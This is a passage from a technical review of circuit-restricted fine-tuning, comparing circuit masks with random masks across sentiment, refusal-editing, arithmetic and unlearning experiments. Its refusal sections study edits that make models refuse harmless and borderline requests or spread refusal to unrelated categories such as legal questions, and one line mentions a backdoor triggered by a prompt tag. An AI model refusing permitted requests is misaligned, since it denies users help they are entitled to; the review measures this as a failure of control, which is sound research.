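The calculation also shows why comparing a masked run with full fine-tuning isn't enough. For a fixed target change, a random mask should leave the side effect about the same on average, because it removes similar shares of the terms that produce each. But researchers usually fix the learning rate and the number of steps, and let the size of the change vary. AdamW changes each free weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. A run with forty times as many free weights therefore changes the model much more overall, and may do more damage for that reason alone.

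### Training the sentiment heads

Nur'aini and colleagues compared a circuit with other sets of heads of the same size. They call their method circuit-targeted supervised fine-tuning (CT-SFT). They looked for the heads that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses to classify Indonesian texts as positive, negative or neutral, which gave them a circuit of about 63 of the model's 512 heads. They then trained those heads and LayerNorm on the same task in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, using 25 to 100 examples from one language at a time.

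In each control, training updated LayerNorm and an equal number of heads from outside the circuit. One control used the least relevant heads, which had negative scores because they favoured the wrong labels. Another used heads with scores near zero, and a third used heads chosen at random.

Before training anything, Nur'aini and colleagues checked that the circuit mattered. Ablating its heads reduced the model's accuracy on Indonesian sentiment by 52.8%, compared with 14.1% for random heads, 3.9% for the least relevant heads and 1.8% for the near-zero heads. In the three-billion-parameter version of the model, the gap between circuit and random heads was even larger, at 53.9% against 4.3%. The model clearly relied on the circuit's heads, although some of the gap was expected, because the researchers had pruned the circuit partly to make the drop from ablating it large.

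If that made the circuit the right place to train, training it should have worked better than the controls. The table shows accuracy for the smaller model, averaged over the four languages, the different numbers of examples and four random seeds. The last three columns show results on Indonesian tests, which the training wasn't meant to affect.

| Trained weights | Sentiment in the new language | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
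|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Circuit | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random non-circuit heads | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| Least relevant heads | 53.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 69.2 |
| Near-zero heads | 50.5 | 65.5 | 39.4 | 58.7 |
| LoRA | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| All weights | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

On the task itself, tuning the circuit scored only 0.8 points higher than tuning random heads. In the larger model, both reached 58.7%, and tuning the least relevant heads reached 59.7%. Heads that the model hardly used for sentiment, or that worked against the right answer, could learn the new languages about as well as the heads it relied on.

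Nur'aini and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *editing* from *recruitment*. Training the circuit edits a mechanism that already does the task, while training other heads recruits spare capacity, so that heads with little role in the task learn to contribute to it. This would also explain why random heads preserved Indonesian sentiment slightly better than the circuit did. Recruitment leaves the original mechanism alone, but editing it for Acehnese also changes what it does with Indonesian, which is the shared-weight problem from the example above. However, the difference is only 0.8 points, and the ablation scores describe the model before training, so they don't show that the other heads learned to contribute to the task.

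The emotion recognition results are the best evidence for training only the circuit. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points when Nur'aini and colleagues trained the circuit and by 5.2 when they trained random heads. The circuit also did better than all three controls in the larger model, where it scored 36.8% and random heads 33.5%. This is a little surprising, because emotion and sentiment are related and might be expected to share heads. A head with a low relevance score for sentiment can still matter for other tasks. Perhaps heads with a small target gradient have to change more to learn sentiment, and so disturb those other tasks more.

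The advantage didn't extend to the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the circuit scored 63.5% in the new languages and 72.0% in English, while the controls averaged 64.5% and 73.3%. On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit and the controls were level in the new languages, and the circuit was 1.2 points ahead in English. *CircuitKIT* also found no advantage in task accuracy, reporting an average difference of −0.001 between circuit and random weights over 16 combinations of selection method and model.

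### A higher score is also a side effect

Oddly, after the model learned to judge sentiment in another language, its accuracy at sorting Indonesian texts by topic rose from 51.3% to 69.3% in the table. In the larger model, it rose from 20.0% to 68.5%. Nur'aini and colleagues count this in the circuit's favour, as good "retention", but the gains show that other behaviour did not stay the same.

Training the circuit doesn't preserve other behaviour better than training random heads, counting both gains and losses. Across the three Indonesian tests, scores moved by an average of 7.7 points after training the circuit and 7.1 after training random heads. With LoRA they moved by about 1 point, but in the smaller model LoRA learned almost nothing about the new languages. LoRA had far fewer trainable weights than the circuit and used the same learning rate, though LoRA users often choose a higher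 one.

The models may have learned how to format their answers. In these tests, the model writes a short reply, and a program looks for one of the allowed labels in it. Before training, the larger model scored only 30.1% on sentiment in the new languages, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so many of its replies probably contained no valid label. Training on any task with one-word answers could fix this and raise the topic score too.

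The same explanation may apply in reverse to full fine-tuning. The larger model scored 1.0% on emotion after full fine-tuning. A model that had only forgotten how to recognise emotions should still score about 20% by guessing among the five labels, so this one was probably giving answers outside those five, perhaps the sentiment labels it had just learned.

Full fine-tuning was also a poor baseline. On the sentence task, it lowered Qwen's accuracy in the new languages, which it was meant to improve, from 62.6% to 39.5%. In the smaller Llama model, perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia rose from 14.2 to 135.7 after full fine-tuning for sentiment. Nur'aini and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method and acknowledge that they didn't tune each method separately. Full fine-tuning might have done far less damage if they had.

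LayerNorm accounts for some of the side effects. Freezing it hardly changed the circuit's accuracy in the new languages (54.2% instead of 54.4%), but Indonesian sentiment recovered from 69.6% to 71.9%. Another test changed a few words to reverse a text's sentiment and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. The model passed 85.8% of cases with LayerNorm frozen and 79.5% with it trained. Every component in a layer reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, so training it weakens the confinement for little benefit.

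### Refusing one kind of request

Refusal is a natural test of control, because even a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. Kasliwal and colleagues tried to make models refuse requests in one category at a time: crime, hate, health advice, legal opinions or sexual content. They tested each category on six Llama and Gemma models, for a total of 30 settings.

The circuit search was described earlier; the edit itself takes four steps:

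1. Starting from the original model, they train one copy on harmful requests followed by the opening of a refusal, such as "I must politely decline".
2. They train another copy on the same requests followed by the opening of a compliant answer. In both copies, only weights in the circuit can change.
3. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. This cancels changes that both copies made, such as getting used to the style of the requests, and leaves what distinguishes refusing from complying.
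4. They multiply the difference by a strength $\alpha$ and add it to the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

where $\theta^{+}$ and $\theta^{-}$ are the weights of the refusing and complying copies.

The circuit consists of the top 15% or 20% of the MLPs' output channels, which is less than 5% of the model's weights. For comparison, Kasliwal and colleagues made the same kind of edit to the MLP output matrices without a circuit mask.

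For crime, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused 42.2% of the harmful requests and 1.2% of the harmless ones. The masked edit raised these rates to 83.6% and 2.6%, and the unmasked edit raised them to 86.0% and 15.4%. The mask thus prevented most of the wrongful refusals and only slightly weakened the intended effect.

Kasliwal and colleagues highlight this case in their text, but it isn't typical. The following are their percentages of refused requests for four of the categories, averaged over the six models.

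| Category | Harmful, masked | Harmful, unmasked | Harmless, masked | Harmless, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 82.7 | 81.6 | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| Health | 41.4 | 44.3 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Legal | 39.1 | 37.6 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Sexual | 65.2 | 60.3 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The benefit is clear only for crime. On health, the model with the masked edit refused fewer requests of both kinds, and on legal and sexual content it refused more of both. On hate, it refused more harmful requests on average, 84.2% compared with 80.6%.

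Individual settings vary even more. For sexual content on Gemma-3-12B, the model refused 84.0% of harmful requests and 1.2% of harmless ones after the masked edit, compared with 65.8% and 2.4% after the unmasked edit. On Llama-3.2-3B, the masked edit was worse on both measures for hate and for health. In the health setting, the model refused 24.2% of harmful requests and 8.4% of harmless ones after the masked edit, compared with 32.8% and 3.2% after the unmasked edit. For sexual content on Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused almost the same share of harmful requests after either edit, but it refused nearly twice as many harmless ones after the masked edit (7.2% against 3.8%).

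Many of the other gaps are tiny. With 500 harmless requests in the test, the difference between 3.2% and 3.4% is a single request.

### Did the circuit mask make the difference?

Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the masked edit's advantage over the unmasked edit to the choice of circuit. But the mask wasn't the only difference, because they trained the masked copies directly for 8 passes through the data and the unmasked copies with LoRA for 25.

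They also chose the strengths of the two edits differently. For the masked edit, they chose the strength that produced the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping wrongful refusals under a cap. For the unmasked edit, they only tried to match the masked edit's rate of refusing harmful requests. This gave the masked edit an advantage on wrongful refusals, the measure meant to reveal side effects.

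The strength of an edit can greatly affect how many harmless requests a model refuses. Kasliwal and colleagues also tried an edit with LoRA adapters on all the linear matrices in Gemma-3-4B, targeting sexual content. In their main comparison for that model, they applied this edit at a strength of 1.5, and the model refused 32.2% of harmless requests. At 1.0, it refused 83.0% of harmful requests and 3.6% of harmless ones, which compares well with 74.2% and 3.2% for the masked edit. They argue that wrongful refusals rise too abruptly for this method to be easy to tune, though they only tried strengths in steps of 0.5.

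All the results come from a single random seed, and they don't seem very stable. In a separate experiment on merging edits, Kasliwal and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B with a masked crime edit refused 81.2% of harmful requests and 1.4% of harmless ones. In the main comparison, the rates for the same model and category are 67.0% and 10.8%. Changing the edit's strength would normally move both rates in the same direction, so something else probably changed as well. The main comparison could therefore understate what the mask can do, but gaps this large make it hard to conclude much from any one setting.

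In a better-controlled test on two models, Kasliwal and colleagues trained the *lowest*-ranked channels instead of the highest-ranked ones, with the same data, number of channels and strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, training the real circuit led the model to refuse more harmful requests in every category than training the lowest-ranked channels did, by 20 points on average. The ranking evidently picked out channels where an edit has a larger effect.

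But editing the lowest-ranked channels also caused fewer wrongful refusals on that model, 1.3% on average against 5.6% for the circuit. For sexual content, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 8.4% to 46.2%, while only 1.8% of harmless requests were refused. Editing the circuit raised harmful refusals further, to 63.8%, but 7.2% of harmless requests were refused. Since both edits had the same strength, we don't know whether a stronger edit to the low-ranked channels would have matched the circuit's rate of harmful refusals, or how many harmless requests the model would then have refused.

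On Gemma-3-4B, training the circuit and training the low-ranked channels gave harmful-refusal rates only about 4 points apart for hate and for sexual content. For health, the model refused 62.6% of harmful requests and 26.4% of harmless ones when the low-ranked channels were trained, against 52.2% and 9.6% for the circuit, so the circuit does look more selective there. Channels that had little to do with refusal before training could still learn much of it, as the recruited heads did in the sentiment experiments.

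### Components that serve several tasks

The circuits for the five categories overlap heavily. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kasliwal and colleagues select 25,395 of 126,976 channels for each category. For an average pair of categories, 57% of the channels in at least one circuit are in both, so about 73% of the channels in one circuit also belong to the other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

An edit aimed at one category therefore changes many of the weights that the model uses for other categories, and also changes its behaviour on them. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this with SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model might be expected to refuse. The crime edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of health requests from 50% to 90%, compared with 80% after the health edit. There were only ten health requests, so the exact figures mean little. But the same pattern appeared in Gemma-3-4B,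 where the crime edit raised refusals of legal requests from 30% to 95%, compared with 75% after the legal edit.

Kasliwal and colleagues welcome this as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, but it is a failure of control for someone who wants a model to refuse help with crimes and still answer legal questions. The mask can't prevent this spread, because it determines which weights change but not in which direction. If two behaviours depend on the same weights, only the direction of the update can separate them. Kasliwal and colleagues don't report how far the unmasked edits spread to other categories, so we can't tell whether the mask reduced or increased the spread.

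*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) traces a similar side effect inside small models trained on two artificial tasks, copy-first and copy-last. The inputs for the two tasks can be identical except for a label indicating the task. The experimenters fine-tuned models to refuse one task, and some of the models also refused the other.

To see why, they ran a model on a copy-first input, which it had learned to refuse, and inserted single activations from this run into a run on the matching copy-last input. In models pretrained on a balanced curriculum, replacing the key input of the second layer's attention was enough to trigger a refusal. That input already mattered for the copying tasks before fine-tuning. So fine-tuning had put refusal into components that both tasks used, rather than building a separate switch at the output. The paper's title suggests a remedy in pretraining,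 since the order and mix of the data affect how separate the two tasks are inside the model, and so how selectively one can change them later.

### What the tests would miss

Most of these studies check for side effects with a few standard benchmarks. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran their repair separately for five kinds of mathematical error in Qwen3-8B. The average score on eight unrelated benchmarks stayed between 66.3% and 67.4%, compared with 66.6% for the original model. This rules out broad damage, but a gain on one benchmark could offset a loss on another in the average.

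Perplexity can miss even large changes in behaviour. In the sentiment experiments, training the circuit raised the smaller model's accuracy on Indonesian topics by 18 points, but its perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia only moved from 14.16 to 14.10.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. On Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge and mathematics scores stayed within about a point of the original, but the edit for sexual content lowered instruction-following from 73.9% to 65.4%. Without that test, the edit would have seemed to do almost no harm to the model's other abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, the knowledge score rose from 33.4% to 41.0% after the same kind of edit, which is hard to explain as an effect of learning to refuse. They give these scores only for the original and masked models, so we don't know whether an unmasked edit would have done worse.

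Their measure of wrongful refusals also leaves out borderline requests. The harmless requests are ordinary instructions, such as "Write three adjectives that describe a day." A model could answer all of these and still refuse a novelist who asks how detectives investigate a burglary. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may cause such refusals. Their example of a "harmful" health request is "Write three words on feeling unwell today", so even some of the intended refusals might annoy a user.

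Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If an edit makes a model do something strange in one reply out of a thousand, a test of 500 requests has about a 60% chance of missing it. Some behaviour appears only under particular conditions, like the backdoor that Masiak and colleagues tied to a tag in the prompt.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures side effects more broadly. It steers one behaviour at a time, increases the strength step by step, and records how 67 behaviours respond. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, but the same measurement would work for weight edits. The paper stresses that a side effect can show up only where the affected behaviour has an opportunity to appear. A multiple-choice knowledge test, for instance, gives a model little opportunity to flatter the user, so the paper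 pools results from different contexts.

Even a set of 67 behaviours covers only what someone thought to include. Fine-tuning sometimes has side effects that nobody would guess from the training data, and restricting it to a tiny adapter doesn't necessarily prevent them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including that training selects a different persona for the model and that the effects follow from the geometry of its internal representations. Each explanation implies a way to predict which datasets will have such effects, but there are too few known examples to test the predictions, so the paper generates more. Researchers could also use these datasets to test masks, by training on each one with a circuit mask, a random mask and no mask, and checking whether the known side effect appears each time.

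## Does a circuit found before training remain the right one during training?

To teach a model a new behaviour, circuit-restricted fine-tuning updates only the weights in a circuit found before training. This makes sense if fine-tuning mostly strengthens the components that already do the task. If ordinary fine-tuning would have moved the task to other components, the restriction freezes weights that needed to change.

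### Early evidence that circuits stay put

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied entity tracking, in which a model keeps track of things a text has mentioned, and concluded that fine-tuning enhances mechanisms the model already has (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024). Jain, Kirk and colleagues examined a similar question in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023).

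In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that this early work found fine-tuning mainly enhances mechanisms the model already has, for example by adding some attention heads. (This is not the Wang group that found the indirect object circuit.) But they suspect that the result depends on the choice of tasks. The early studies often used tasks the model could already do, such as completing the sentences about Mary and John. Others trained on general data instead of examples of the task. Training is unlikely to build new mechanisms in a model that already gives the right answer, but people usually fine-tune a model because it does something badly.

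### Tracking circuits through arithmetic training

Wang and colleagues therefore chose five arithmetic tasks that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, did badly: adding and subtracting, multiplying and dividing, continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for instance, the model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 78.3% after training with LoRA at rank 8.

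At the start and at ten checkpoints during training, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit made up of the top 5% of edges. They then calculated an average rate of change:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n \cdot N}\times 100\%$$

Here $d_1$ is the number of edges that changed between the start and the first checkpoint, $d_2$ is the number that changed between the first and second checkpoints, and so on through the last of the $n$ intervals. $N$ is the number of edges in the initial circuit. They calculated the same rate for components.

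Edges changed two to three times as fast as components. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and edges changed mostly in the middle layers. The early layers hardly changed. The changes shrank as training went on. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with full fine-tuning and in two larger models, and they conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit mainly by rewiring components.

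A mask can select components but not edges, so if most of the components stay the same, a mask made before training still makes most of the right ones trainable. But counting components is a lenient test, because a component presumably belongs to the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. It can lose nearly all its connections and still count as unchanged.

The circuits found before training had faithfulness above 80% on most tasks, although the model usually gave the wrong answer. This is possible because faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model, not with the correct answer. In a model that can't add, a faithful circuit shows how the model arrives at its mostly wrong sums. Someone who trains only this circuit assumes that a correct method can develop in the same part of the model.

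### Giving more capacity to the layers that change

Wang and colleagues used their findings to improve LoRA. Their method, CircuitLoRA, gives rank-32 adapters to the five layers whose edges change most and rank-8 adapters to the other layers. They compared it with ordinary LoRA at rank 16, which has slightly more trainable parameters, and with a control that gives the higher rank to five random layers. The table shows accuracy averaged over five random seeds.

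| Method | Add/subtract (to 300) | Multiply/divide | Sequences | Common multiples | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| Five random layers | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
| CircuitLoRA | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |

Wang and colleagues report that CircuitLoRA improves on standard LoRA by an average of 2.46%. This appears to be the average difference in percentage points over nine tests, the five in the table and four more with other ranges of numbers for addition and subtraction. CircuitLoRA also scored higher than the version with random layers in all nine, by 4.0 points on average, so the choice of layers seems to have mattered.

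CircuitLoRA used a higher learning rate for the chosen layers in most tests. On sequences, where it gained the most, that rate was twice that of ordinary LoRA. Wang and colleagues list no learning rates for the random control, so part of the advantage may come from faster learning.

CircuitLoRA still gives every layer an adapter, so it isn't circuit-restricted fine-tuning. It also needs more than a circuit found before training. Wang and colleagues pick the five layers by comparing the circuits before and after fine-tuning, so they have to fine-tune the model once before they can choose the layers. The result is evidence that circuits contain useful information about where to train, but that information comes from the changes that training made.

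### Circuit distance and circuit stability

*Navigating by Old Maps* most directly challenges using a circuit found before training. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a series of tasks and tracked the circuits throughout. In most runs, they trained the model on a target task while also training it to keep its original answers on another task, usually OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They treated each weight matrix of a head or an MLP as a separate component.

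They first measure the effect of each edge $e$ by patching it:

$$I(e) = \left|\,L_e(x) - L(x)\,\right|$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$ and $L_e(x)$ is its output with that edge patched. *Circuit distance* adds up how much these effects change between the model before training and the model after it:

$$CD = \sum_{e} \left|\,I_{\text{after}}(e) - I_{\text{before}}(e)\,\right|$$

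They divide the total by the largest range of effects they observe, to make tasks comparable.

*Circuit stability* describes a single version of the model. The researchers draw two random samples, each a fifth of the task data, and rank all the edges by their effects on each sample. Stability is the average correlation between the two rankings. A value near 1 means the model uses much the same circuit whichever examples it processes. A low value suggests it hasn't yet developed one consistent way of doing the task.

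Circuit distance doesn't show whether training has strengthened the old circuit or changed which edges matter most. Suppose three edges have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If training doubles all three, the old circuit has become stronger, as circuit-restricted fine-tuning assumes, and the distance is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. If training instead swaps the effects of the strongest and weakest edges, the task now depends most on what was the weakest edge, but the distance is still 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.0. Stability doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it doesn't compare the old model with the new one.

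### Attention circuits change more than MLP circuits

The table shows results for four tasks on Mistral-7B after ordinary fine-tuning. *Induction* means continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". In *reverse*, the model reverses a short list. FEVER and zsRE test factual knowledge. Distances are in units of 0.00001.

| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
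|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The attention part of the circuit changed about two to three times as much as the MLP part and was less stable. The researchers connect this with an older idea that attention heads carry out skills while MLPs store knowledge. In their account, skills move to new components during training, while knowledge mostly stays in place. They suggest that knowledge is harder to move because the MLPs have far more parameters.

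One exception to this pattern is a test of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, where the MLP distance was slightly larger than the attention distance (0.95 versus 0.89). The formula adds up edges, and the model has far more attention matrices than MLP matrices, so the comparison also depends on how the researchers averaged their totals, which they don't explain.

Circuits changed even when the model was trained only on examples it already answered correctly, 500 per task. On the pronoun task, the distances were 0.80 for attention and 0.89 for the MLPs, only slightly less than with the ordinary training data. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

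A follow-up paper, *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), listed the 50 most important components in Mistral-7B before and after full fine-tuning on four tasks, including the familiar one about who got the drink. Only 9 to 12 of the 50 components on the later list (18% to 24%) were also on the earlier one. This is better evidence of migration than circuit distance, because strengthening the old components equally would leave the list unchanged.

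Some of the difference may be measurement error, because two samples of data produce somewhat different rankings even on the same version of the model. Chen and colleagues don't report how much two lists made from the same model would overlap, so we don't know how far these figures are below the achievable maximum.

### 800 components from the circuit or at random

If the important components change during training, a mask based on the old circuit should be a poor way to choose which components to train. *Navigating by Old Maps* tests this by training Mistral-7B in three ways: updating all weights, updating only 800 components from the circuit, and updating only 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP components. Each set of 800 is about a fifth of the total.

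On arithmetic, training the circuit gave clearly better accuracy than training the whole model, but no substantial advantage over training random components. The benefit came from restricting the update, and which components were trained mattered little. This agrees with the earlier comparisons of sentiment heads.

The researchers suggest that the old circuit contains only some of the components the model will need. The mask freezes the rest, so training has to work around them. As evidence, they found that the circuit changed more in restricted training than in full training. But restricted training has to make larger changes to the weights it can update, so this could happen even if the mask left all the right components trainable.

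There are also two reasons to doubt the experiment itself. First, the researchers write that accuracy on arithmetic never rose above its level before training, but elsewhere they report that full fine-tuning on arithmetic, with the same second task, raised accuracy by 32.6 points from a starting level below 40%. Second, in their tables for arithmetic, accuracy on OpenBookQA after restricted training is mostly between 24% and 27%, close to the 25% a model would score by guessing among the four options. The experiment therefore can't show whether either mask protects the model's other abilities.

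The researchers also tried larger circuits. If the old circuit leaves out components that become important later, a larger one should include more of them and eventually outperform a random set. They report that this happens at about 3,000 to 3,500 components. They acknowledge that this is nearly 80% of the components, and that training so much of the model is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

The advantage is also tiny. Across nine sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, arithmetic accuracy averaged 73.7% for circuits and 73.4% for random sets. The best circuit reached 76%, and the best random set reached 75%. Accuracy could hardly have differed much at the largest sizes, because any two sets that large share most of their components.

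### Removing knowledge and removing a skill

Earlier studies often found that training located components worked much better than training random ones. The researchers think this is because those studies mostly edited facts or made models unlearn them. These tasks depend on MLPs, whose circuits change less during training, so a circuit found before training is still a reasonable guide. The researchers call the apparent success of these methods an "illusion of effectiveness".

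To test this, they made Mistral-7B unlearn the induction task and the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In the table, "forgetting" is the percentage of wrong answers on the task the model should unlearn, and "retention" is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Unlearned task | Trained components | Forgetting | Retention | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
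| Biology | All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| | Circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 87.3 | 32.4 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| | Circuit | 95.5 | 36.7 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

The results were in the predicted direction. On biology, the circuit did better than random components by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. On induction, it did better by only 0.3 and 0.8 points, respectively.

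But a lead of two points is too small to explain the large advantages earlier studies found. The experiment also has only one task of each kind, and biology and induction differ in many ways besides the balance between MLPs and attention. The idea does fit the sentiment experiments, where the researchers trained attention heads, and training random heads worked almost as well as training the circuit.

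An old circuit may also suit unlearning because unlearning removes something the model can already do. Breaking a behaviour requires interfering with the components that currently produce it, and the old circuit lists those components. When the model is taught something new, it may have no components that already do it. This can't be the full explanation, however, because it would predict a clear advantage for the circuit on induction too.

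### Training the circuit that training produces

The same researchers then fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, identified the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and trained only that circuit's components in the original model. They report substantial gains in accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA.

This supports their view that old circuits fail because they are out of date. The method isn't practical, since anyone who uses it already has a fully fine-tuned model. It also weakens the case for control, because the mask now comes from the unrestricted training it was supposed to avoid.

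One way around the problem is to reuse circuits from simpler tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this with Pythia on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division, then used the merged circuit to choose layers for CircuitLoRA. The model reached 65.5%, compared with 67.2% when they used circuits from the two-step task itself, 62.3% with random layers and 61.1% with LoRA at rank 16. The merged circuit therefore gave most of the benefit of a circuit found on the new task, but only because that task combined two they had already studied.

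### Predicting the later circuit

Chen and two colleagues try to predict the later circuit from a very short training run. All three also co-wrote *Navigating by Old Maps*, so their new paper develops that paper's argument but isn't an independent check on it.

Their method extends attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate described earlier:

1. They train the model briefly, with 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate. Call the resulting change in the weights $\Delta\theta$.
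2. They use attribution patching to calculate each component's score $E$ in the original model.
3. They estimate how quickly the score changes as the weights move in the direction of $\Delta\theta$. They do this at the original weights and again at a point $K$ times as far away as the brief run went.
4. They average the two rates, multiply by the distance, and add the result to the original score:

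$$E_{\text{later}} \approx E + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

5. They repeat this for ten values of $K$ and rank the components by their average predicted score.

$S$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, and $\theta$ is the original weights. Suppose a component has a score of 2, which rises by 1 per unit of distance at the start and by 3 per unit at the far point, four units away. Its predicted score is 2 + ½ × (1 + 3) × 4 = 10. A component that matters little now can therefore rank at the top if training is quickly making it more important.

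Chen and colleagues found that even for the highest-ranked components, the original score was at least ten times smaller than the part they added. So the ranking depends mostly on the direction in which training changes the model, and very little on the model's current circuit.

The prediction assumes that training continues in roughly the direction in which it starts, and it covers only the early part of training. Chen and colleagues use values of $K$ up to about 80. Ordinary training, with a learning rate 100 times that of the brief run, would cover a similar distance on the same 1% of the data, and would then make three passes through all of it. The formula may well still pick out useful components.

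Chen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to train in Mistral-7B. In one set of experiments they trained the top 20% of individual weights and froze the rest. In another they used LoRA everywhere but gave important components a higher rank. The table shows accuracy on true-or-false logic problems and on arithmetic.

| Basis for the choice | Logic, top 20% | Arithmetic, top 20% | Logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
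|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Original model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Model after the brief run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted later model | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

(They also tested language understanding, but their own results there are exactly ten points higher in this comparison than in their main table.)

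The predicted ranking did best. On arithmetic, though, the ranking made after the brief run already gave most of the improvement over the original model's ranking. Extrapolating seems to matter more for hard problems. As Chen and colleagues lengthened the arithmetic problems to seven digits or six steps, accuracy fell steeply with the simpler rankings and much less with the predicted one.

The table also conflicts with the group's earlier finding. Choosing weights by their importance in the original model beat choosing at random by 12.0 points on arithmetic, and by 7.1 points with LoRA, but made almost no difference on logic. The arithmetic tests differed, because the model now chose among seven answers instead of writing its own. Still, a circuit found before training can evidently be a better guide than chance for a skill like arithmetic, even if it is far from the best one.

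Training all the weights gave 15.7% on arithmetic, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven options. A model that learned so little is a poor baseline, and it may also be a poor guide for choosing $K$. Chen and colleagues decided which values of $K$ to try by checking which ones best predicted the important components in fully fine-tuned models. They later trained a small network to choose $K$ automatically, but they trained it on the same comparison. The predictions therefore depend partly on fully fine-tuned models, as well as on the original model and a brief run.

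It is also unclear whether the method works because it predicts the later circuit. On the four tasks where Chen and colleagues compared lists of 50 components, their predicted list contained 28% to 36% of the components that were important after full fine-tuning, compared with 18% to 24% for the original model's list and 18% to 22% for the list from the brief run. The brief run was no better at identifying the later circuit, yet the ranking based on it led to much higher accuracy on arithmetic. This comparison is loose because the overlap and the accuracy come from different tasks, but it suggests that a ranking can be useful for training without matching the circuit that training would produce.

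The comparison with random and original rankings covers only accuracy on the target task, so it can't show whether a predicted circuit limits side effects better than a random one. Chen and colleagues did measure general abilities when they compared their method with other published ones.

### Components that do a task and components worth changing

A circuit search looks for the components that perform a task. The components worth changing in training may be different, even if those that perform the task stay the same throughout.

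Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, choose which components to train without first finding any that perform the task. They work mainly with image models and call the attention heads and MLP blocks that their method selects an adaptation circuit. They select these components before the model has a classifier for the new task, so it can't yet perform the task.

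To score a component, they attach a temporary classifier with tiny random weights, scramble patches of an image, and use EAP-IG to estimate how strongly the resulting change in the component affects the classifier's output. They use only 32 images, divide each score by the component's size, and select components up to a fixed total number of parameters.

On part of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, training the selected components gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a random selection with the same number of parameters. On photographs of birds, training the selected 5% of the model for five passes over the training data gave 79.1% accuracy, while training the other 95% gave 77.4%.

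Yet the method chose a substantially different set of components when it used a different random classifier. Only 26% to 38% of the components in either set were in both, compared with 10% to 16% for random sets. This hardly affected accuracy, which changed by at most 0.1 points when Kialy and Ben-Artzi averaged the scores from up to ten classifiers. They don't claim that an adaptation circuit explains the model, and they decline to interpret its individual parts.

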